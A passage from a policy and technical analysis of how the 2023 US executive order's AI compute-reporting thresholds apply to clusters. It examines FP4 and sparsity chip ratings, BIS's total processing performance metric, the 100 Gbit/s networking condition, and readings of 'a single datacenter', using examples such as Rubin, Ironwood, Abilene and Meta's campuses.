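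| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |

The 12-billion-parameter model did about as well as the same model trained in FP8 on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, it scored 62.58 percent, compared with 62.62 percent for the FP8 version. It scored nearly three points lower on coding, which Nvidia suspects was partly due to noise in the test. Because the comparison model used FP8, the experiment does not directly show how the model would compare with one trained in a 16-bit format.

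The result for Nemotron 3 Ultra is impressive for its scale but less conclusive. Nvidia took copies of the 550-billion-parameter model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16, trained it for another 74 billion tokens and compared its loss with that of the main run. In the copies from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap widened slightly over that time, from just under 0.3 percent to about 0.33 percent. A model trained in BF16 from the start, which Nvidia did not attempt at this size, might therefore have finished further ahead. In the copy from 16 trillion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.03 percent, but this is weak evidence about FP4 because training was approaching a breakdown that affected both formats. Switching to BF16 did not prevent the breakdown, so FP4 was probably not its cause.

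Agrusa and colleagues made the most direct comparison with BF16, though on smaller models. They also found that short experiments can mislead, because the ranking of FP4 methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. They consider small but persistent losses of accuracy an unsolved problem in low-precision training.

None of these models trains entirely in FP4. When Agrusa and colleagues used it for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They got their good results by keeping the last 15 percent of the network in BF16. Nvidia's 2025 paper reports a similar breakdown, and 16 percent of the main matrix layers in its 12-billion-parameter model stayed in BF16. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the last 16 of 108 layers and several other parts stayed in higher precision.

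These exceptions slow training more than their share suggests, because the BF16 part runs so much more slowly. If 15 percent of operations stay in BF16 and the rest run in FP4, a Rubin GPU's peak for the whole job is:

1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 35,000 + 0.15 ÷ 4,000) = 16,200 trillion operations per second

That is less than half the FP4 rating. The figure is rough because 15 percent of the layers may not account for 15 percent of the operations. Nvidia's 2025 paper also suggests using an 8-bit format for the sensitive layers, which would raise the result on Rubin to about 30,400 trillion.

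### What FP4 training does to this reading

A reading that counts only training formats still excludes FP64, but it can no longer exclude FP4. Nvidia now lists 35,000 trillion operations per second as Rubin's "NVFP4 Training" rating, and a regulator could reasonably point to that label and to the word "maximum". The owner could answer that no one has shown a large model training at that rate, because part of the work must stay in a longer format. The threshold would be about 2,900 Rubin GPUs at the FP4 rate, 6,200 at the mixed rate, or 25,000 at the BF16 rate, depending on which reading prevailed.

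Under this reading, a cluster's legal size could also change without any change to the hardware. A cluster of 15,000 GB200 GPUs has a peak of 7.5 × 10^19 operations per second in FP8 and 1.5 × 10^20 in FP4. If the order had still been in force when Nvidia published its 12-billion-parameter result in September 2025, that publication might have required the cluster's owner to start reporting. Trump had revoked the order eight months earlier, so in practice the argument over training formats never extended beyond BF16 and FP8.

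The evidence also does not yet reach the scale of training the order was concerned with. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, this gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the model threshold.

### Total processing performance

BIS had already dealt with the format problem for exports. On 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the order, it published a rule in the Federal Register (2023) that rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. Older export measures had also adjusted for the length of numbers. The formula is:

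TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The 32-bit totals inside a matrix unit therefore do not affect the bit length. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest dense rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip's number formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

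For the H100 SXM, the format barely matters:

989 × 16 = 15,824

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Both are more than three times 4,800, one of the levels at which BIS controlled chip exports. In the rule's own example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

BIS defined TPP for a single chip, but the values for a cluster's chips can easily be added up. The order's figure of 10^20 operations per second is 10^8 trillion, which converts to a TPP of 1.6 × 10^9 at 16 bits. The drafters would still have to choose a number format for the conversion, since the same figure at 8 bits gives a TPP of only 0.8 × 10^9. They would choose it once, in the text of the law, so owners would not have to.

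| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Chips needed for 1.6 × 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 15,824 | 15,832 | no rating | 101,000 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 36,912 | 36,912 | no rating | 43,300 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 (one GPU) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 26,700 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 11,400 |

TPP is the same in every format only if halving the number of bits exactly doubles the speed. This isn't the case for Rubin, whose TPP is 64,000 in BF16 and 140,000 in FP8 or FP4. Because the highest value counts, a company could own less than half as many of these GPUs without reporting as it could if the BF16 value counted. TPP still varies much less between formats than the raw ratings, which are almost nine times as high in FP4 as in BF16.

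Google's TPU 8i, a chip for running models, seems to differ in the other direction. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, 1,152 of these chips reach 11.6 × 10^18 operations per second in FP8, or about 10.1 × 10^15 each. Gupta and Mugazambi give the same rating for FP4. If both labels are right, FP4 is no faster than FP8 on this chip, and its TPP is about 80,600 at 8 bits but 40,400 at 4 bits.

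The main objection to TPP as a measure of training capacity is that it counts one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations. The results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that, for most of a model's layers, a 4-bit operation is nearly as useful as a 16-bit one. A GB200 has the same TPP in both formats, but with 15 percent of the work in BF16 and the rest in FP4, its peak is about 6,900 trillion operations per second, 2.8 times its BF16 rating. TPP does not reflect this gain, and the raw FP4 rating overstates it as fourfold.

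## How sparsity ratings double the figure

Many accelerators have two peak ratings for the same number format. The dense rating assumes that the chip multiplies every number. The sparse rating, usually twice as high, assumes structured sparsity, a hardware feature that skips zeros placed in a fixed pattern. In FP8, a cluster needs about 50,500 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the dense rating, but about 25,300 at the sparse rating. The 2023 order does not specify which rating to use.

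### What the chip skips

The usual pattern, two-in-four (2:4), allows at most two nonzero numbers in every group of four consecutive numbers. Nvidia has supported it since the A100's generation, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that AMD's GPUs and Meta's own accelerators, among other chips, support it too.

Suppose part of a network has two rows of four weights and multiplies each row by the inputs 2, 3, 1 and 1, then adds up the products. To fit the pattern, a developer replaces the two smallest weights in each row with zeros, ignoring minus signs:

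| | Original weights | Result | Weights in the 2:4 pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.2, −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9, 0, 0, −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.1, 0.6, −0.5, 0.2 | 1.7 | 0, 0.6, −0.5, 0 | 1.3 |

The original rows take eight multiply-accumulates, or 16 operations, and the new rows take half as many. As Qin (2026) explains in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, the chip stores only the remaining weights, each with a two-bit index of its position. It uses the index to pick out the matching input and skips the rest, so it can finish in half the clock cycles.

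The rating doubles because chip makers count all 16 operations, including the eight that the chip skipped. The arithmetic units are no faster, so one block of an H100 still carries out 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, but the sparse rating is based on 8,192. The extra operations represent useful work only if the network can do without the missing weights. In the example, the second result falls from 1.7 to 1.3, and a developer would normally have to retrain the network to make up for such errors.

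### Two ratings on a specification sheet

Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, both marked with an asterisk. The footnote in Nvidia's data sheet reads "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." Someone who overlooked the footnote would calculate a BF16 peak of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of 60,000 H100s, which is above the threshold. The cluster's peak without sparsity is 5.9 × 10^19, which is below it.

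Readers can't spot the mistake from the number alone, because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's dense FP8 rating. Likewise, 989 trillion is both its dense BF16 rating and its sparse TF32 rating. On its page, Nvidia promises about that speed in TF32 "with zero code changes", although the table marks the figure as sparse.

The next table gives peaks in trillions of operations per second and the number of chips needed to reach 10^20.

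| Chip and format | Dense peak | Sparse peak | Chips needed (dense) | Chips needed (sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, BF16 | 989 | 1,979 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| H100 SXM, FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 50,500 | 25,300 |
| GB200 (one GPU), BF16 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| GB200 (one GPU), FP8 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| GB200 (one GPU), FP4 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
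| GB300 (one GPU), FP4 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 5,000 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 50,000 | 2,900 | 2,000 |

The GB200's peak is eight times higher for sparse FP4, at 20,000 trillion operations per second, than for dense BF16, at 2,500 trillion. Changing the format from BF16 to FP4 multiplies the dense figure by four, to 10,000 trillion, and using the sparse rating doubles it. Nvidia gives the same dense FP4 rating for the original Blackwell design.

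On the newest chips, the sparse rating is no longer always double the dense one. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that programmers mostly ignored structured sparsity and that chip designers responded to this. Nvidia raised the GB300's dense FP4 rate by half and left the sparse rate unchanged. AMD removed sparsity support from its MI355X for several 8-, 6- and 4-bit formats to save space on the chip.

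Press comparisons can mix sparse and dense ratings. When Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) compared the chip's sparse rating of 50,000 trillion operations per second with Blackwell's dense rating of 10,000 trillion, a fivefold gain. The gain is 3.5-fold if both ratings are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse.

### Speed-ups in finished models

Most measurements of 2:4 sparsity come from running trained models, and few show a speedup close to twofold. Qin timed the matrix multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model in FP8. Sparsity made them 1.42 times as fast on an H100, and 1.33 and 1.65 times as fast on two other Nvidia GPUs. When the H100 ran the whole model, it processed prompts only 27 percent faster, because sparsity doesn't speed up the other operations.

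Measured speedups from sparsity vary widely with matrix size and software. *SpenseGPT* reports a speedup of up to 2 times on Nvidia's B200 for large matrices, but small ones sometimes ran slower than in dense form. An image model in *Mind the Approximation* (2026) ran at half its dense speed on an H100. On an AMD chip, *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found a median speedup of only 6 percent, which is within measurement noise.

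Pruning also damages a model unless its developer retrains it. In Qin's tests, the FP8 model's score on grade-school math problems fell from 55 percent to 3 percent after pruning. A version that other researchers had retrained on 13 billion tokens did about as well as the dense model.

The GB200's highest rating, sparse FP4, has the weakest support. For FP4, Blackwell chips use a stricter pattern that keeps or drops numbers in adjacent pairs. Qin retrained a model for that pattern on one billion tokens, and it solved 13 percent of the problems, while the dense FP4 model solved 46 percent. Longer retraining might close the gap, but Qin did not test that.

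Qin also found that switching to a shorter number format, when one is available, is usually better than using sparsity. On the H100, sparse 16-bit multiplication was slower than dense FP8 and had at least five times the error, although both are rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. In 2026 vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, dropped support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it.

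### Speed-ups in training

Training is harder to speed up with sparsity than running a finished model is. The weights change at every step, so the selection of which ones to drop has to be updated repeatedly. Training also uses each weight matrix in two orientations. The groups of four must lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products, and a matrix that fits the pattern along its rows may not fit it along its columns.

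By 2024, researchers had sped up training with sparse weights, usually with a small loss of accuracy. One method, SLoPe, prunes the weights a second time for the other orientation. *Compression Trinity*, a 2026 thesis, reports that SLoPe sped up complete training runs by a factor of 1.25 on models with billions of parameters. If the same gain held on a cluster of H100s training in FP8, about 40,400 chips would do the work of 50,500 without sparsity. That is much closer to the dense count than to the sparse count of 25,300.

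In the more recent *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, Haziza, Chou and colleagues at Meta (2025) left the weights dense and applied the pattern to activations, the intermediate values that a network computes from its input. With a suitable design, most of these values are already zero, so forcing them into the pattern loses little. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 63 billion tokens finished with an error score of 2.652, compared with 2.651 for the dense version. The team emulated sparsity in that run, so it did not measure training speed. In separate timings, the part of the network that uses the method ran up to 1.3 times as fast.

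Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, made both weights and activations sparse for part of training, then switched to dense training to recover the lost quality. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 30,000 sparse steps and then 30,000 dense ones. Its average score on six tests was 52.7 percent, the same as the dense model's. With sparse steps throughout, the average was about 50.8 percent.

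The paper calculates a speed-up of 1.35 for the 1-billion-parameter model from timings of individual multiplications. It also gives 1.39 for a 7-billion-parameter model, but that figure is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Only 10,000 of that model's 48,000 steps were sparse. If the dense model also took 48,000 steps, the speed-up could not exceed 48 ÷ 38, or 1.26, even if the sparse steps took no time at all. If a sparse step runs 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, as the paper estimates, the speed-up would be about 1.13.

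None of these experiments comes close to the scale of training that the order addressed. On this evidence, the dense rating is the better measure for a law about training capacity. It may slightly understate what a skilled developer could get from the hardware, but the sparse rating overstates it by much more.

### From silence to "without sparsity"

Under the 2023 order, a company could defend either rating. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest figure the manufacturer publishes, which is usually the sparse one. But the order counts operations per second, and a chip does not perform the multiplications it skips. The case for the dense rating seems stronger, partly because counting skipped work would remove any clear upper limit. Madhyastha and colleagues combined 2:4 sparsity with dropping whole columns and measured multiplications up to seven times as fast as dense ones, well beyond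 any published sparse rating.

BIS had already addressed the issue for exports in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that introduced total processing performance (TPP). BIS agreed with a commenter that its earlier measure of chip performance was ambiguous because it did not define "operations". If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, a technical note to the control sets its TPP at the dense value. A chip with a dense 16-bit peak of 200 trillion operations per second therefore has a TPP of 3,200, below the control level of 4,800, whereas its sparse rating would have given it a TPP of 6,400.

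The 2024 proposed rule, as printed in the Federal Register, measures a cluster's theoretical maximum "for AI training, without sparsity", so the higher sparsity ratings do not count. BIS gave no reason for adding "without sparsity" and did not define sparsity.

For the H100, the added words rule out the count of 25,300 chips but still allow either 50,500 in FP8 or 101,000 in BF16. For the GB200, they allow counts from 10,000 to 40,000. The added words also matter less on newer chips. Rubin's sparse FP4 rating is only 1.43 times its dense one, while its dense FP4 rating is almost nine times its dense BF16 rating.

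A company would still have to find the dense rating, and halving the sparse one no longer always gives it. For a cluster of 8,000 GB300 GPUs, halving the sparse FP4 rating gives a peak of 8 × 10^19, which is below the threshold, but the actual dense peak is 1.2 × 10^20, which is above it.

BIS did not add "without sparsity" to the proposed rule's separate trigger for models. A developer who trained with sparse matrices could therefore argue that skipped operations do not count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token would include them.

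### Sparsity under another name

A change of label could reopen the question. When Nvidia launched Rubin, it called the relevant feature "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression", according to SiliconANGLE, and SemiAnalysis noted that Nvidia did not mention sparse ratings. If the proposed rule had been in force then, an official could have argued that compression is not sparsity and that the full 50,000 trillion operations per second counted.

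Nvidia has since made that argument difficult. At an industry conference in August 2026, it called the feature "adaptive sparsity" and described a 2:4 format that skips values close to zero, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia's current Rubin page labels the 50,000 trillion figure "NVFP4 Inference" and footnotes it "Sparse specification". The footnote to the 35,000 trillion training figure reads "Dense specification". The proposed rule would exclude the higher figure because it is sparse, and probably also because it is not a training rating.

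The export-control wording may be easier to dispute here. Nvidia says most models need no changes to use the feature, which suggests the chip can take an ordinary dense matrix and drop values as it runs. An official could describe that as processing a dense matrix at 50,000 trillion operations per second. The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the figure more clearly, as long as everyone agrees on what sparsity means.

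If a definition counted only the operations a chip carries out, the result would not depend on what the manufacturer called its sparse mode. If Nvidia's Rubin skips half the multiplications in that mode, it carries out about 25,000 trillion operations per second. Its dense rate of 35,000 trillion is higher, and would therefore be its theoretical maximum in FP4.

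## The networking condition and what it joins together

Under the 2023 order, a cluster's machines had to be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". This condition determines which machines belong to the same cluster, and therefore which peaks the owner adds together. An owner with 200,000 H100s on a hundred unconnected networks has a hundred small clusters, none large enough to report. The order does not explain the condition, but the likely reason is that chips need fast links to train a model together.

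### What machines exchange during training

At each step of training, the chips run a batch of data through the model and calculate a gradient, a list of how each of the model's weights should change. To use many chips at once, developers usually give several groups of chips a full copy of the model and split the batch among them. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard training needs chips that sit close together on fast links because the groups must exchange gradients at every step.

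The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and a 16-bit gradient, one copy is:

100 billion × 16 bits = 1,600 Gbit

Groups often exchange gradients in a ring. Each group passes pieces of its gradient to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Once the sums are complete, they go around the ring again so every group has all of them. With N groups, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, a factor given in the Google DeepMind paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). In this example, two groups would send 1,600 Gbit each, and sixteen would send 3,000 Gbit each.

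*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) assumes that a step for a model of this size takes 4.9 seconds of computation. To finish the exchange in the same time, two groups would need a link of about 330 Gbit/s. In simulations of standard training, Douillard and colleagues found that keeping the chips computing 95 percent of the time requires about 300 Gbit/s, while *Eager Updates* reports 471.5 Gbit/s. These figures are for the whole connection between two groups, however many chips each group has.

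The traffic per chip can be much lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that keeps 10 to 20 copies of a model, each spread over thousands of GPUs. Each GPU exchanges only its own part of the gradient, in messages that Meta expected to be 200 to 500 megabytes. If sixteen GPUs exchange a 500-megabyte message in a ring, each GPU sends about 7.5 Gbit, which takes 0.075 seconds at 100 Gbit/s. A training step on this system takes about 20 seconds, which leaves time for many such messages.

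Spreading one copy of a model over thousands of GPUs creates traffic that is more urgent, because GPUs that share the work of a single layer have to exchange results in the middle of the calculation and often sit idle until the data arrives. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta keeps this traffic on the fastest local links and sends gradients over the longer ones, since the chips can keep computing while gradients travel. Delay matters as well as speed, but the order sets no limit on delay. In Meta's network, a message between two parts of the same building takes about 15 times as long to arrive as one within a rack.

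### Transitive connection as a graph

The order's test can be applied by drawing every machine and network switch as a point and every link faster than 100 Gbit/s as a line. All the machines that can reach one another along these lines form one cluster, and its capacity is the sum of their peaks. In a large datacenter, nearly all of these paths run through switches.

Suppose a datacenter has two halls, each with 60,000 H100s on a fast internal network. Each hall has a peak of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at the chip's dense 16-bit rating, which is below the reporting threshold of 10^20. Together they exceed it, so whether the owner has to report depends on the links between the halls.

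| Links between the halls | Total bandwidth (Gbit/s) | Clusters | Peak of each cluster | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 400 Gbit/s | 400 | 1 | 1.19 × 10^20 | Yes |
| One at 50 Gbit/s | 50 | 2 | 5.9 × 10^19 | No |
| 4,000 at exactly 100 Gbit/s | 400,000 | 2 | 5.9 × 10^19 | No |

If the limit applies to each link, two halls joined by a single 400 Gbit/s cable count as one cluster, but two halls joined by 4,000 cables of 100 Gbit/s each do not, even though their total bandwidth is a thousand times greater.

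The single 400 Gbit/s link could still be useful for training, because each hall could average its gradients internally and send one copy across. Sending that copy would take 4 seconds for the 100-billion-weight model, which is feasible if steps are at least that long. For a model with 2 trillion weights, a size that Salpekar and colleagues mention, it would take 80 seconds, four times as long as one of Meta's steps. The halls could train a model of that size together only by leaving their chips idle most of the time or by exchanging data less often.

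Two halls joined by a slow link may still be able to work together by exchanging data less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports that, in one simulation of a 5-billion-weight model, keeping chips computing 90 percent of the time required 104 Gbit/s with standard training and 1.7 Gbit/s with a method that synchronizes only occasionally.

The order also doesn't require the connecting link to carry training traffic. Google's racks of TPU 8t chips, for example, have one network for training and connect to another for storage and other services, according to Google Cloud. If two halls had separate training networks but shared a storage network with links over 100 Gbit/s, a literal reading would count them as one cluster. To keep them counted as separate clusters, the owner would have to check every connection between them. The networking condition therefore probably does little to divide a modern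 datacenter into separate clusters.

A narrower reading would use the speed available to each machine when the network is busy. Large networks often have less capacity between areas than within them. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's network for training Llama 3, the ratio of capacity between areas of a building to capacity within them was 1:7, later improved to 1:2.8. If every GPU had a 400 Gbit/s port and all of them sent data to other areas at once, each would get about 57 Gbit/s at the old ratio and 143 Gbit/s at the new one. On this reading, the network would have been several clusters before the improvement and one afterward. But "networking of over 100 Gbit/s" more naturally describes the equipment's rated speed, which is also easier for officials to check.

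### Per port, per chip or per machine

The order does not specify where to measure the 100 Gbit/s. Early papers on the order did not settle this either. Sastry and colleagues describe the condition as a transitive connection above that speed, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes it as networking bandwidth above that speed.

The answer can change the result for ordinary hardware. *Moving to ICSC* (2025) describes servers at the University of Naples that each have two H100s, two 25 Gbit/s ports, two 100 Gbit/s ports and one 200 Gbit/s port. Google Cloud lists datacenter bandwidth per chip for its TPUs and offers machines with four chips. The table gives bandwidth in Gbit/s, summed across all of a machine's ports.

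| Machine | Per chip | Per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Naples server with two H100s | 225 | 450 |
| Four TPU v5p chips | 50 | 200 |
| Four TPU v6e or Ironwood chips | 100 | 400 |

All three machines exceed 100 Gbit/s when measured as a whole, but only the Naples server exceeds it per chip. It does so only if other ports count in addition to its 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand port (InfiniBand is a type of network common in supercomputers). With the InfiniBand port alone, the server has exactly 100 Gbit/s per chip, which does not exceed the threshold.

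A per-port limit follows the wording most closely, since a graph consists of individual links. It is also the easiest to avoid, because an owner could replace each 400 Gbit/s port with four 100 Gbit/s ports, keeping the same total bandwidth with no link over the limit. Owners may also split traffic this way for ordinary engineering reasons. Google Cloud describes the TPU 8t's training network as "multi-planar", meaning chips connect through several parallel networks.

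Adding up a machine's ports prevents this kind of splitting but makes the threshold very easy to meet. A server with eight GPUs would meet it with only 13 Gbit/s per GPU. Measuring per chip avoids both problems but has the least support in the order's text, which describes connected machines and never mentions chips.

### Exactly 100 Gbit/s

"Over 100 Gbit/s" excludes a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s, which is a standard product speed. The supercomputer Frontera, for example, connects its servers with HDR-100, a 100 Gbit/s version of InfiniBand, according to *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026). If the limit applied to each port, a cluster with only 100 Gbit/s links would not meet the order's condition, however high its peak performance.

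The order's figure looks like a data rate in one direction, which is what makers of network cards normally quote. An official could still argue that a 100 Gbit/s link is faster than its name suggests. A 100-gigabit Ethernet link sends about 103 Gbit/s over the cable, because it adds bits to the data to keep the signal readable. It can also send and receive at the same time, for a total of 200 Gbit/s.

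Chip makers don't always follow that convention for links between their own chips. Google Cloud lists each Ironwood chip's bidirectional bandwidth to other chips as 1,200 gigabytes per second. That equals 9,600 Gbit/s, which Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* gives as 9.6 terabits per second. The bandwidth in one direction would be half that.

### Links inside a rack or pod

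Accelerators often have a second, much faster set of links to their neighbors. Nvidia's NVLink joins the GPUs in a server or rack, and Google's inter-chip interconnect joins up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in a group called a pod. Both are far faster than 100 Gbit/s, but it isn't clear that either counts as "data center networking".

Industry usage suggests that chip-to-chip links such as NVLink don't count as datacenter networking. Makhija's Google slide deck *TPU Rack Overview* (2025) labels the links within a pod a "Scale-Up Network" and the links between pods a "Data Center Scale-Out Network". Google Cloud's specifications list the inter-chip interconnect and the data center network separately. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on optical switches, treats NVLink and the Ethernet between servers as independent networks. However, chip-to-chip links are networking inside a datacenter, so a plain reading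 could include them.

The question has mattered little in practice for Nvidia's GPUs, because no single rack comes close to the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a current rack delivers about 5 × 10^17 operations per second in 8- to 16-bit formats. A cluster would need about 200 racks to reach the threshold, and ordinary datacenter links would have to connect them.

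It matters more for Ironwood, whose datacenter bandwidth is exactly 100 Gbit/s per chip. A full pod has an FP8 peak of 4.25 × 10^19 operations per second, so three connected pods would exceed the threshold. Whether they form one cluster depends on how the official reads the condition:

- If the limit applies per machine, the 400 Gbit/s of each four-chip machine joins the three pods into one reportable cluster.
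- If it applies per chip and the inter-chip interconnect counts, each pod is a separate cluster below the threshold.
- If it applies per chip and the interconnect doesn't count, every four-chip machine is a cluster of its own.

Under either per-chip reading, Google could have connected any number of Ironwood pods without reporting them. The drafters can't have wanted that, which is a good argument for the per-machine reading. The problem may not last. According to Google Cloud, the TPU 8t has up to four times the datacenter bandwidth of the previous generation, which would be up to 400 Gbit/s per chip if that generation is Ironwood.

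### From 100 to 300 Gbit/s

In its 2024 proposed rule, BIS raised the limit to "greater than 300 Gbit/s". BIS gave no reason in the Federal Register notice but asked for comments on the new figure. Like the order, the notice does not specify where to measure the speed. It is also inconsistent about the type of network. Its introduction refers to "networking", which could easily include NVLink, while the text of the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking".

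Each main generation of network cards has doubled the speed of the last. The examples for the three faster speeds are the per-GPU connections in Nvidia's own designs.

| Card speed (Gbit/s) | Example | Over 100 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Frontera | No | No |
| 200 | Nvidia's A100 servers | Yes | No |
| 400 | Nvidia's H100 servers | Yes | Yes |
| 800 | Nvidia's GB300 racks | Yes | Yes |

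On a per-port reading, the order effectively requires cards of at least 200 Gbit/s, and the proposed rule requires at least 400 Gbit/s because no common card runs at 300 Gbit/s. BIS plausibly chose 300 Gbit/s to capture networks built for training on H100s and newer chips and to leave out older or general-purpose networks. A figure between the speeds of two generations of cards would also have avoided the dispute over links that run at exactly the limit.

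BIS may also have raised the networking limit to compensate for dropping the requirement, in the proposed rule, that the machines be in a single datacenter. With a higher limit, fewer links between distant sites would be fast enough to make the sites count as one cluster. This explanation is weaker, because links between large datacenters can easily run at 400 Gbit/s or more.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) describes the new limit as a higher threshold. Taken alone, the limit is higher, because raising it removes lines from the graph, which can split a cluster but never join two. But few owners would have escaped reporting as a result. A cluster of A100s with 200 Gbit/s cards would need about 321,000 chips to reach 10^20 operations per second in a 16-bit format, and a typical H100 cluster with 400 Gbit/s cards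 would exceed both the old and new limits.

The proposed rule's higher limit of 300 Gbit/s would have made avoidance easier if BIS had applied it to each port. Under the order, the owner of 120,000 H100s would have to divide each 400 Gbit/s connection into four links to avoid reporting. Under the proposed rule, two links of 200 Gbit/s would be enough. If BIS had instead added up the ports on each machine, neither split would work, and a server with eight GPUs would exceed the limit with 38 Gbit/s per GPU.

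## What counts as one co-located cluster

Under the 2023 White House order, machines counted as one cluster only if they were connected by a fast network and "physically co-located in a single datacenter". The order does not define a datacenter, and the industry uses the word for anything from one building to a site with more than twenty. Depending on the reading, the owner of 129,000 connected H100s could have had one reportable cluster or none.

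### Possible readings of "a single datacenter"

At least four things could count as a single datacenter:

- a hall, which is one room of server racks in a larger building
- a building
- a campus, which is a group of buildings on one site
- an availability zone, a cloud company's term for one or more datacenters that it runs as a unit, with power and networking separate from its other zones

Few people would call one room of a larger facility a datacenter. An availability zone is also a poor fit, because it can include several datacenters and the order requires a single one.

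The other two readings match ordinary usage. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta (2025) writes that it emptied "five production data centers" to make room for one AI cluster, so here each building is a datacenter. But a caption in the same article describes Meta's data centers as "typically made up of multiple buildings in a single location", and the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the largest AI sites, also counts a whole campus as one datacenter.

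The order's likely purpose favors counting a campus as one cluster, because whether machines share a building is a poor guide to what their owner can train. Neighboring buildings can train a model together, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several of them, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

### Three campuses under each reading

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that each has 103 megawatts of power for computing and the capacity of 127,000 H100s, measured by 8-bit ratings. That matches the capacity of 50,000 GB200 GPUs, the most that each building can run on one network according to the site's developer, Crusoe (2025). A construction filing for the second building lists four data halls. The table assumes that the other buildings also have four.

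Meta has built two smaller clusters that each fill five buildings. One has 129,000 H100s in the five emptied datacenters, which stand side by side. Converge Digest reports that Meta dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled the network capacity to join them. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes the other, a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs and four halls in each building. The table gives the dense 16-bit peak of each unit in operations per second, assuming the chips are spread evenly.

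| Reading | Abilene | Meta, 129,000 H100s | Meta, 83,000 GB200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | 3.1 × 10^19 | no published hall count | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| One building | 1.25 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Whole campus | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.28 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^20 |

The owner of Abilene would have nothing to report if "datacenter" meant a single hall, and eight clusters to report if it meant a building. If it meant the whole campus, the owner would report one cluster at ten times the threshold, provided that links of over 100 Gbit/s connected the buildings.

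Meta would report both of its clusters if each campus counts as one cluster, but nothing if each building does, because none of the buildings comes close to the threshold. Using 8-bit ratings doubles every figure in the table but moves none across the threshold. With FP4 ratings, a single Abilene hall would be reportable, and so would one of Meta's GB200 buildings.

### Where a campus ends

The campus reading requires a boundary, which is not obvious at some sites. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, consists of ordinary datacenter buildings, weatherproof tents and rented space spread along the full length of a business park. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that each tent has the capacity of about 29,000 H100s, or 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second in a 16-bit format. By the end of November 2026, the estimate for the twelve working tents was 351,000 H100s. If each tent counted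 as a separate datacenter, Meta could leave all twelve out of its reports, although their combined peak is about 3.5 times the threshold.

Epoch AI counts buildings as one cluster if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings do not have to share a network. This definition works well for a public database, but a company with a legal duty to report would need a firmer distance limit.

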